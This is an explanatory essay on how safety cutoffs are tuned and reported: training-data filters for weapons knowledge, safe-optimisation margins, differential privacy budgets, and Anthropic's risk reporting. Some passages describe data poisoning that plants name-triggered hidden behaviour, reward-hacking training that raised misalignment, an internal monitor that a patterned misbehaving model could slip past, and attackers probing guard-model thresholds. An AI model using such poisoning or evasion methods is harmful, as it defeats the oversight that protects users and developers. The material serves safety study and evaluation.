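Refusal thresholds and prompt certificates guard a model that already has dangerous knowledge. A training-data filter is meant to keep the model from learning it, by removing documents before training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off a refusal threshold but would find it much harder to teach the model the missing knowledge. The conservatism parameter is the filter cutoff, the score above which the filter removes a document.

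### What moves with the cutoff

A filter can have up to three stages. A keyword list picks out documents that mention particular viruses, for example. A classifier scores these documents for harm, and the filter removes those above the cutoff. Some developers add a review by a larger model, which can return wrongly flagged documents to the training data.

Suppose a collection has 100 million documents, and 100,000 of them are harmful. As in the earlier guardrail classifier example, scores average 0 for harmless documents and 3 for harmful ones, and both sets have a standard deviation of 1.

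| Cutoff | Harmful documents kept | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50,000 | 135,000 |
| 2 | 15,900 | 2.3 million |
| 1 | 2,300 | 15.9 million |

The harmless documents that a filter removes are the ones that most resemble harmful ones. For a filter aimed at biological weapons, these would include vaccine research and virology textbooks.

The classifier has to score every document the keyword list passes on, wherever the cutoff is set, so moving the cutoff doesn't change how much compute filtering takes. But a developer who wants to know how a cutoff affects the model has to train a model on the filtered data. Trying 20 cutoffs therefore takes 20 training runs, whereas a developer can try 20 refusal thresholds on recorded scores with almost no compute.

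### Two experiments from 2025

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each for about five days on 128 high-end processors. Training had a main phase on web pages and a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The researchers aimed to remove from the training data biology that goes along with knowledge of biological weapons but is harmless enough to test openly.

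A language model extracted 6,178 keywords from 15,231 scientific papers on these topics. Both filters flagged any document containing at least two of these keywords, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed flagged documents to a classifier and removed only those in which some passage scored above 0.0105.

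O'Brien and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the final-phase documents. They did little tuning, to avoid overfitting, and preferred removing too much to removing too little. They also released a model filtered with a cutoff of 0.5, which removed 2% of those documents, but left that model out of their main comparison.

The table shows results on two versions of a biology test. In the first, the model gets all four answers and picks one. In the second, it rates each answer without access to the others. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

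| Filter | Final-phase documents removed | Biology test, choices shown | Biology test, choices hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong (keywords only) | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier in final phase) | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both phases | 5.0% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

All the filters worked, but removing nearly twice as much data in the final phase made no clear difference. The strong filter did slightly better on one version of the test and slightly worse on the other. Each version had about 1,000 questions, so gaps of one or two percentage points could be due to chance.

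The size of the effect also depends on the test. The strong filter removed all measurable knowledge when the answer choices were hidden, but only 42% of the model's advantage over guessing when they were shown. Part of the remaining advantage may be skill at multiple-choice tests, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this test. However, O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

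After being deliberately retrained for 10,000 steps on papers about the removed topics, the filtered models still did worse on questions about those topics than an unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards for open models had typically failed within a few hundred steps. However, the filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a filter gives little protection if the model can search the web.

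Filtering added only 0.83% to the compute used for training, even with the classifier in both phases, and about half of that went into generating examples for the classifier. Without the keyword list, the classifier would have had to run on every document, which would have raised the total to roughly 3.5%.

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To choose a cutoff, they trained models on data filtered at different cutoffs and plotted the loss of harmful knowledge against the loss of useful abilities. At the cutoff they chose, 0.939, accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of language, code, mathematics or science.

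Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. They give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The estimate is probably also somewhat too high, because they appear to have chosen the cutoff using the same test results they reported.

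The two cutoffs, 0.0105 and 0.939, apply to scores from different classifiers, so they can't be compared. O'Brien and colleagues report theirs alongside the share of documents it removed, and Chen and colleagues picked theirs from a trade-off curve. Neither group derived its cutoff from a limit on how much the model may know.

### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

Chen and colleagues also tried a second review. Their most accurate classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used it to check what a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

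The accuracy figures had pointed the other way. They came from documents that language models had written for the purpose, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents were too different. This is the same distribution shift that invalidates a calibrated refusal threshold. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of removed documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents removed):

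F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, set their cutoff where F1 was highest on held-out data. This method is convenient but isn't based on safety. A cutoff with 90% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.90. A stricter one with 75% precision and 99% recall has an F1 of 0.85, so it would not be chosen, although it leaves only a tenth as much harmful text.

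A token-level filter removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. This is useful because models can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from scraps of it in English web pages. A token-level filter can remove only the French from such a page, while a document filter must keep or discard the whole page.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Yet the document classifier had the higher F1, 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier. The first score is measured over documents and the second over tokens, so a developer can't use F1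 to choose between the two kinds of filter. Among token classifiers, those with a higher F1 produced more effective filters.

Rathi and Radford also varied the cutoff so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter cutoffs removed more medical ability but also made the models worse at everything else. Larger models made up for some of the lost text by learning more from what was left. Additional label errors did the most damage when there were few to begin with, so replacing a very good classifier with a good one did more harm than replacing a poor one with a worse one.

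In these experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of a far larger open-weight model, with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot then measured how many tasks each model could solve in a test of exploiting real software flaws.

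| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57 it would have gained without them. The model still became much better at hacking, most likely because harmless programming material teaches much of what hacking requires, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. A stricter cutoff for cyberattack material would not remove that programming material.

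Filtering may work better for biology than for software exploitation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small share of documents. Exploiting a software flaw depends more on general skill. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier identifies text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove any text that improves medical ability.

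The cuts did serve a narrower purpose. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and the released model scored below DeepSeek's, while the uncut version would have scored above it. But this standard depends on competitors' models, so it loosens whenever a competitor releases a stronger one.

### What a derived cutoff would need

Deriving a cutoff would require proving a limit on how much harmful material remains in the data at that cutoff, and a limit on what a model can learn from that amount.

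The 299-example test for a 1% miss rate works for filters too, but it needs a random sample of the harmful documents in the training data, which is hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list missed only 2% of the harmful documents in their test, but those documents were scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the list itself had flagged. The test therefore couldn't measure how many harmful web pages the list missed.

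A limit on the miss rate also doesn't limit how many documents get through. An earlier study found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. If an attacker adds 25,000 such documents, a filter that misses 1% lets 250 through.

Nobody appears to have proved the second step for language models. Rathi and Radford measured trends relating filtering to ability, but only for the models and data they tested. A proof would be hard because it would also have to cover what a model can learn from all the harmless text, as Moonshot's result shows.

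### When less harmful data has more effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that removing harmful data sometimes increases its effect, which complicates any such proof. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The copy never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

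Their explanation is that if every example has both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the model has no reason to connect the hidden trait with the name rather than with the numbers. The model can learn from the ordinary lists that numbers alone don't go with the trait, so it connects the trait with the name.

The same thing happened with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 examples of cheating on a task's grading, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%.

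Filtering can involve the same exchange of harmful text for clean text. To keep the amount of data constant, Chen and colleagues replaced the documents they removed. O'Brien and colleagues used as replacements documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had then approved. Clean text that closely resembles the harmful text is a sensible replacement because it keeps useful biology in the training data, but this kind of text strengthened hidden behaviour most in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

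This reversal is unlikely to have happened in the 2025 studies. It needs a feature, such as a name, that appears in the harmful examples but not in the clean ones, and it appeared when harmful examples made up a large part of the data. In a set of 30,000 number lists, the German answers peaked when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and below that share, removing more poisoned lists reduced the effect. Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, on small models and did not test training from scratch. The danger is therefore greater for a small fine-tuning set than for a web-scale collection.

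Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Their result is a problem for any filter that scores documents one at a time, because the effect of a document depends on what else is in the data. The calibration rule for refusal thresholds requires that errors never increase as the threshold gets stricter, and a filter cutoff may not meet that condition.

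Clarke and colleagues also give a simple formula for how much of a hidden trait a model picks up, as a fraction L of the full trait:

L = 1/(1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name. However much clean data there is, L stays below 1/(1 + c/nₚ).

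If the formula were a theorem, a developer could derive a filter's cutoff from it. To keep L below 1%, the filter could let through at most c/99 poisoned examples. That is 15 examples if c is 1,500, the value Clarke and colleagues chose to illustrate the formula, and 151 if c is 15,000. But Clarke and colleagues present the formula only as a possible explanation, and it fails to predict that a large enough number of poisoned examples can work without any clean data. The developer would also need to know c for the model before training it, much as a user of SafeOpt needs to know the norm of a function before measuring it.

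## What guarantee remains after tuning

A developer who tunes a conservatism parameter may lose the guarantee completely or keep most of it. How much remains depends on whether the theorem still applies to the new value and, if it doesn't, on what the developer has tested. The table gives an example of each outcome, using methods from earlier sections.

| What remains | Example of a value in use | What the developer can still claim |
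|---|---|---|
| The theorem, with a weaker number | Erase-and-check with a d of 2 instead of 6 | It covers additions of up to two tokens |
| The theorem, under a stronger assumption | Harm guardrail with an α of 0.001 and a δ of 5% | It holds if the true hypothesis has a prior above 2% |
| Only a test result | TRPO with a limit of 0.01 on the average change | Policies tended to improve in the simulations tested |
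| Nothing | A confidence multiplier of 2, copied from another machine and never tested on this one | No failure rate for this machine |

The theorem also still applies to a calibrated threshold if the developer relaxes the target miss rate from 1% to 5% and recalculates the threshold, but the guaranteed bound is then 5%.

Sometimes the guarantee that remains after tuning is too weak to use, as with the theorem that Achiam and colleagues proved for CPO. The theorem holds for any step limit, but its bound on the cost is too loose to be useful at a limit of 0.01. It also applies to an exact update, which their software only approximates, so the software itself is supported only by test results.

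In the guardrail example, α must be below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, so an α of 0.001 and a δ of 5% require a prior above 2%. At most 49 hypotheses can have a prior that high, because priors add up to 100%. The developer is therefore assuming that the true hypothesis is one of these. That assumption may be wrong, but other people can look at the list and object.

A developer can also sometimes shrink a margin without weakening the guarantee. The SafeOpt theorem originally calculated the margin's multiplier from the most information that any set of measurements could provide. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that the theorem still holds with the information gained so far, which is usually less and so gives a smaller multiplier.

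### Working back from the value in use

To find out what a tuned value still guarantees, a developer can put it into the theorem's formula and solve for one of the other quantities. For SafeOpt, solving for the norm gives:

largest norm covered = β − (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

In the main experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, R/√λ was 0.1 and δ was 0.01, so the noise term subtracted from β was at most about 1.0 after 20 measurements. A multiplier of 6 would therefore have covered every function with a norm up to about 5, and a multiplier of 2 those with a norm up to about 1, but the test functions had a norm of 10.

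The result is worse when R/√λ is 1, meaning the noise variance in the model matches the real noise, as it did in their first test. With a δ of 0.01, the noise term is at least √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03, even before any measurements. That is already more than 2, so the theorem doesn't certify a multiplier of 2 for any function, even the zero function, which has a norm of zero.

For a multiplier of 2 to satisfy the formula, the requirement would have to be loosened to δ = e⁻², or about 0.135, even with a norm of zero and no data. If λ is 0.01, as in that test, a single measurement raises the logarithm of the determinant to 4.6. A multiplier of 2 allows a total of only 2² = 4 under the square root, so after that measurement no δ below 1 satisfies the formula.

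The other commonly used constants do little better in this setting. A multiplier of 3 is also below 3.03. A multiplier of 4 covers norms up to 0.97 before the first measurement, norms up to 0.28 after it, and no norms after two measurements that are far apart.

A multiplier of 2 may still be safe, because the theorem gives a sufficient value and a smaller one may be sufficient too. The failure probability can be calculated exactly for the function that is zero everywhere. After one measurement with normally distributed noise, the bounds with a multiplier of 2 miss this function somewhere about 4.4% of the time, although the theorem cannot rule out a failure rate of 100%. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* similarly says that constants in general often invalidate the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

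A different theorem may also cover the same multiplier. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that a constant multiplier roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole search. The limit holds exactly if the function is a random draw from the model and the model's settings are correct. Under those conditions, a multiplier of 2 gives each trial at most a 2.3% chance of being unsafe.

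Berkenkamp and colleagues used this multiplier to tune the flight controller of a small drone in 30 trials, none of which was unsafe. If each trial has at most a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of the 30 is unsafe is at most 68%. Lowering that bound to 1% would have required a multiplier of about 3.4. The 68% assumes that every trial is as close to the safety limit as the rule permits, and most trials in a search are much further from it.

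Developers should check newer theorems for this difference too. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for example, states its safety theorem per iteration.

### Privacy theorems that accept any setting

Some theorems hold for any value of a parameter and give the guarantee for that value. The best-known examples come from differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the output of a computation. For a language model, the record might be a passage of training text and the output is the trained model.

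Consider two datasets that are identical except for one record. Under the definition that *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) uses, a training method A is private if, for any such pair D₁ and D₂ and any set S of possible outputs:

P[A(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D₂) is in S] + δ

The conservatism parameter is ε, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. The tiny number δ is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails. If δ is small enough to ignore, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with the record as without it.

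This ratio also limits what an attacker can infer. If the attacker suspects that a certain record was in the training data, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest probability ratio | Highest level a 10% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 99.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

To train a model this way, a developer limits how much each example can change an update and then adds random noise. A theorem converts the amount of noise, the number of updates and the chance that each example enters an update into a value of ε. The developer controls all three, so the calculation doesn't depend on an unknown fact about the world, such as the norm in SafeOpt, and the result holds for any training data.

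The differential privacy theorem still applies after ε is tuned. If the model performs too badly, the developer can reduce the noise and calculate the new, larger ε, which gives a weaker but still valid guarantee. There is no threshold in the theorem for when ε is small enough, so a tuned ε doesn't miss a theoretically derived value.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that a Google team trained from the start with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 updates, each on about 518,000 text sequences. The noise added to each update had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute.

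The team then tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of roughly a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, whereas every Gemma model that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some. The protection also reduced performance. VaultGemma scored 11% on a trivia test, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size without this protection scored 40%. The team compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

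The ε of 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed fewer than three copies of a document. *VaultGemma* counts repeated sequences separately. For a passage that appears seven times, the general rule for groups of records gives an ε of 14, or a ratio of about 1.2 million, and a larger δ. The same rule applies to a person whose writing fills many different sequences. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) makes the broader point that the guarantee depends on the privacy unit (what counts as one record) and where the noise is added, as well as on ε.

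Many organisations choose weaker settings. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) reports that values of ε vary more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about them. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Ted uses the 10% example to argue that values above 5 don't look great, but notes that real deployments use them anyway. The theorems still hold for these deployments, but at an ε of 8 the guarantee allows an attacker to become almost certain. Real attackers may learn much less, because the limit has to hold even for an attacker who already knows every other record.

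Tuning on the private data can still make the stated ε too low. Suppose a developer trains ten models on the same records, each with an ε of 2, and publishes the best one. The choice depends on all ten runs, and the simplest theorem for combining them gives an ε of 20. More refined theorems can give a lower figure, but the developer can't simply report the winning run's ε of 2.

### Testing the tuned value

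When no theorem covers the value in use, a test can still support a claim about it, provided the developer fixes the value first and tests it on data that played no part in the choice. If a guardrail classifier misses 30 of 1,000 fresh harmful requests at the chosen threshold, its miss rate is below about 4% with 95% confidence. This bound holds whether the threshold came from a theorem, months of tuning or a guess.

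As with a calibrated threshold, this guarantee covers only requests from the same source as the test.

Data used for tuning don't support the same claim as fresh data, because when a developer tries many settings, a bad one can pass by luck. Suppose a developer tries 50 settings of a robot's controller in the same 30 scenarios, and every setting would fail in 10% of scenarios in the long run. If the results are independent, at least one of the 50 settings has an 89% chance of passing all 30 scenarios. In 30 fresh scenarios, that setting would have a 96% chance of failing at least once.

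If a setting fails the test on fresh data and the developer adjusts it and reruns the same scenarios, the second result is no longer independent of the choice of setting. A developer who expects several attempts can collect new scenarios for each one or apply the same correction used when testing several candidates.

Safe optimisation has a less obvious form of this problem. Developers usually fit a Gaussian process's settings, such as its length scale, to the data. But in optimisation the model's predictions also determine where to measure next, so a wrong length scale can steer the search away from the measurements that would correct it. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that the bounds then no longer reliably contain the true function. They chose these settings before the drone flew and kept them constant.

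*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* lists many other safe-optimisation projects that did the same. It also cites one in which wrong settings led to safety violations, and notes that it isn't always clear how to choose the settings for an unknown function. Fixing them early avoids reusing data, but they still have to be correct.

The 30 drone trials were not independent, because the algorithm chose each one using the results of the others. For a claim about whole searches, they count as one clean search. One clean search is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% per search, by the same calculation that requires 299 clean examples for a 1% limit.

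More searches on the same drone would lower that figure, but only for that drone. To make a claim about drones in general, a developer would need to test many drones.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In another experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues first counted settings as safe whenever the drone followed its target position closely enough. The algorithm moved towards aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped after a serious crash. They then added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm stayed within it. A larger multiplier would not have fixed the problem, because the aggressive settings counted as safe under the first definition.

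### Whether trial and error is allowed

All these tests are suitable only when the developer can accept some failures. Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt is meant for cases where every trial must be safe, including the first. For example, a developer tuning brain stimulation must not harm the patient while looking for a good multiplier.

They argue that if a developer finds a constant by trial and error and then runs SafeOpt without any violations, the complete procedure includes the earlier trials and is essentially a different algorithm. Suppose each tuning search has a 4% chance of an unsafe trial, about the average they measured for a multiplier of 2. Ten independent tuning searches then have a 34% chance of at least one unsafe trial, even if the final search has none.

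The argument is sound for patients, but many machines can tolerate failure. Fiedler and colleagues describe robots for which a crash is just an unsuccessful experiment. Allowing a few crashes may even lead to a better result, because the algorithm can try riskier settings. For such cases, they recommend algorithms that allow for crashes and learn from them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes several methods of this kind, including some that learn to avoid crashes from a simple record of which trials succeeded.

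Accepting some unsafe trials can also restore a formal guarantee. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023), the user chooses the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials. The algorithm adjusts its safety margin after each trial, much as Gibbs and Candès adjust their thresholds. This keeps the share of unsafe trials within the limit without assuming anything about the shape of the safety function. If the safety readings are noisy, the limit holds with a probability that the user also chooses.

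In a search of 25 trials, a 10% limit on unsafe trials permits two, and a limit below 4% permits none. With no assumption about the machine, any untried setting might be unsafe, so a search can be sure of meeting the lower limit only if it stays with settings already known to be safe. The method of Zhang and colleagues therefore does not avoid the problem Fiedler and colleagues described, since it allows occasional unsafe trials instead of making assumptions about the function.

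A simulated crash harms nobody, so a developer can try hundreds of multipliers in a simulator, pick one, and test it in fresh simulated searches. This gives a statistical guarantee, but only for the simulator. To apply it to the machine, the developer has to assume that the multiplier fails no more often there than in the simulator. That assumption may be wrong, because a simulator may leave out the vibration or delay that causes an accident.

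A simulator is more useful for estimating a quantity that a theorem needs, such as LoSBO's slope limit L, as Fiedler and colleagues suggest. If the steepest slope in the simulator is 2, a developer could set L to 3. The theorem then applies as long as the steepest real slope is at most 50% steeper than the simulated one and the noise stays within its own limit. The developer can compare that 50% with the simulator's past errors. Setting L to 3 instead of 2 shortens by a third the distance the algorithm can move from each measurement.

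## How a tuned margin should be reported

Companies that follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already have to document a safety margin. Each company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, for example by defining levels of capability that would call for stronger safeguards. When it compares a model with these limits, it must leave a margin that is appropriate for the risk. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests understated its abilities, and that people will get around the safeguards.

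The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises the Code's requirement as a duty to quantify the margin. The Code's wording is looser. It specifies no formula, unit or minimum size, so a company could try to comply by writing a paragraph of reasoning. Compliance doesn't require a theorem, although Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the theorem for the harm-bounding guardrail, chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

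The Code is more specific about documentation. For each model, the company gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk, describes the margin and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. The public may get only a summary, and the company can remove anything from it that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's binding AI Act.

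### A public register of privacy settings

Disclosure is simpler in differential privacy because the field has a standard number to publish, ε, which limits how much one record can affect what a system reveals. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) interviewed people who had used the method for *Differential Privacy in Practice* and found no agreement on how to choose ε. They proposed an "Epsilon Registry", a public record of deployments and their settings, so that organisations could learn from each other's choices.

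For years the only substitute was an informal list, Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which collected the settings that organisations had published. The main list includes only projects that disclose both ε and the privacy unit. Projects that only mention using differential privacy go at the end.

Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, including Kohli, Mulligan and Desfontaines, then drafted a register design for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). They want the register to help industry agree on good practice, let regulators judge a new deployment against earlier ones, and give companies a reason to publish their choices. An editorial process would check the entries.

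The register now exists. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* explains that practitioners had struggled to develop good practice because they could see so little of what others were doing. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* describes a study, done before the launch, that showed practitioners a prototype containing 21 real deployments. The practitioners welcomed it but pointed out that publishing these choices takes effort and carries risk for the organisation.

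NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) also covers how to read such claims. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy guarantees less than that, because it only limits how much an attacker's odds can change. The guidelines arrange what a buyer should check in a pyramid, with ε near the top and matters such as security and data collection lower down, since a small ε is little help if someone can steal the original records.

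A register of refusal thresholds would be much less useful than a register of the ε values used in differential privacy. An ε of 2 has the same mathematical meaning in any two systems with the same privacy unit, but a threshold of 0.3 is meaningful only for the classifier that produces the score. Developers could instead compare miss rates and false positive rates, provided they measured them on the same examples.

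### Misses, gaps and changed definitions

AI laboratories publish long system cards and risk reports, but few of the numbers in them describe a margin. Anthropic illustrated its August biology update with a diagram of the old and new classifier boundaries, but gave neither threshold. The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed more about another filter, which monitors how the company's own staff use its models.

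The first stage of that filter flags suspicious activity, and the second removes likely false alarms before researchers read the rest. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage reduced false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives.

An invented example shows why a company might accept this. Suppose the first stage flags 18,500 harmless records and 20 harmful ones, and the second leaves 100 harmless and 9 harmful. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 records a week, so they would need about seven years to read everything the first stage flagged and just over two weeks to read what the second left. Mowshowitz points out that losing harmful records matters less if the losses are random, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly will still get caught. If the losses follow a pattern, such a model could escape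 detection. Readers can debate this tradeoff only because Anthropic reported both kinds of error.

The report also disclosed a gap that a miss rate would not have shown. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time.

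If a classifier misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks, but 5% of harmful requests arrive through a channel where it doesn't run, the overall miss rate is about 6%, and a better threshold cannot bring it below 5%.

Anthropic later had a model search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

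This is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic writes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would therefore blend in among red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 were a random sample of the 378, there could still be as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the 378, at 95% confidence, even though none were found in the sample. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it changed its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said that similar unknown problems were now more likely.

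Changes in definitions also make reports hard to compare. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to refer to AI that can "significantly help" people who want to make them, and now refers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that its models may provide significant uplift to people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold. A reader told only that the models do not meet the threshold could not tell whether the threshold had changed.

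Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to make them strict. But he expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he thinks such changes should require much stronger justification. A company that makes one could at least report the result under both the old wording and the new.

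OpenAI has chosen a broader format, the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of its process, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

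A safety case, like a guarantee, has a claim, assumptions and support for the claim. It connects them with an argument rather than a proof, so two competent readers can disagree about whether the conclusion follows. The exact values and test results are therefore more important, because a reader cannot check the argument without them.

### Reviewers who see more than the public

Outside reviewers sometimes see evidence that a company removes from its public report, and that evidence can change their view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. All three work with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models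 were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards.

People who saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A member of the public who read the published report carefully would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find out.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers state that none of their conclusions changed during the process.

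A second review concerned a number close to a limit. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if AI doing the research doubles the pace of AI progress. In public it reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

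The public statement was compatible with the central estimate, but it would also have been compatible with an estimate of 1.3. An early warning depends on how close the estimate is to the limit and how uncertain it is, and the statement left out both. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

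Reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found a miscounted survey response and asked for larger samples. In a small survey, one miscounted answer can noticeably change the result.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have a good reason to keep some details private, since published thresholds can help people probe a filter. How much they help depends on what an attacker can see. Someone who has downloaded an open guard model can score a thousand versions of a request on their own computer. If they also know the threshold a particular service uses with that model, they can send only a version that scores below it.

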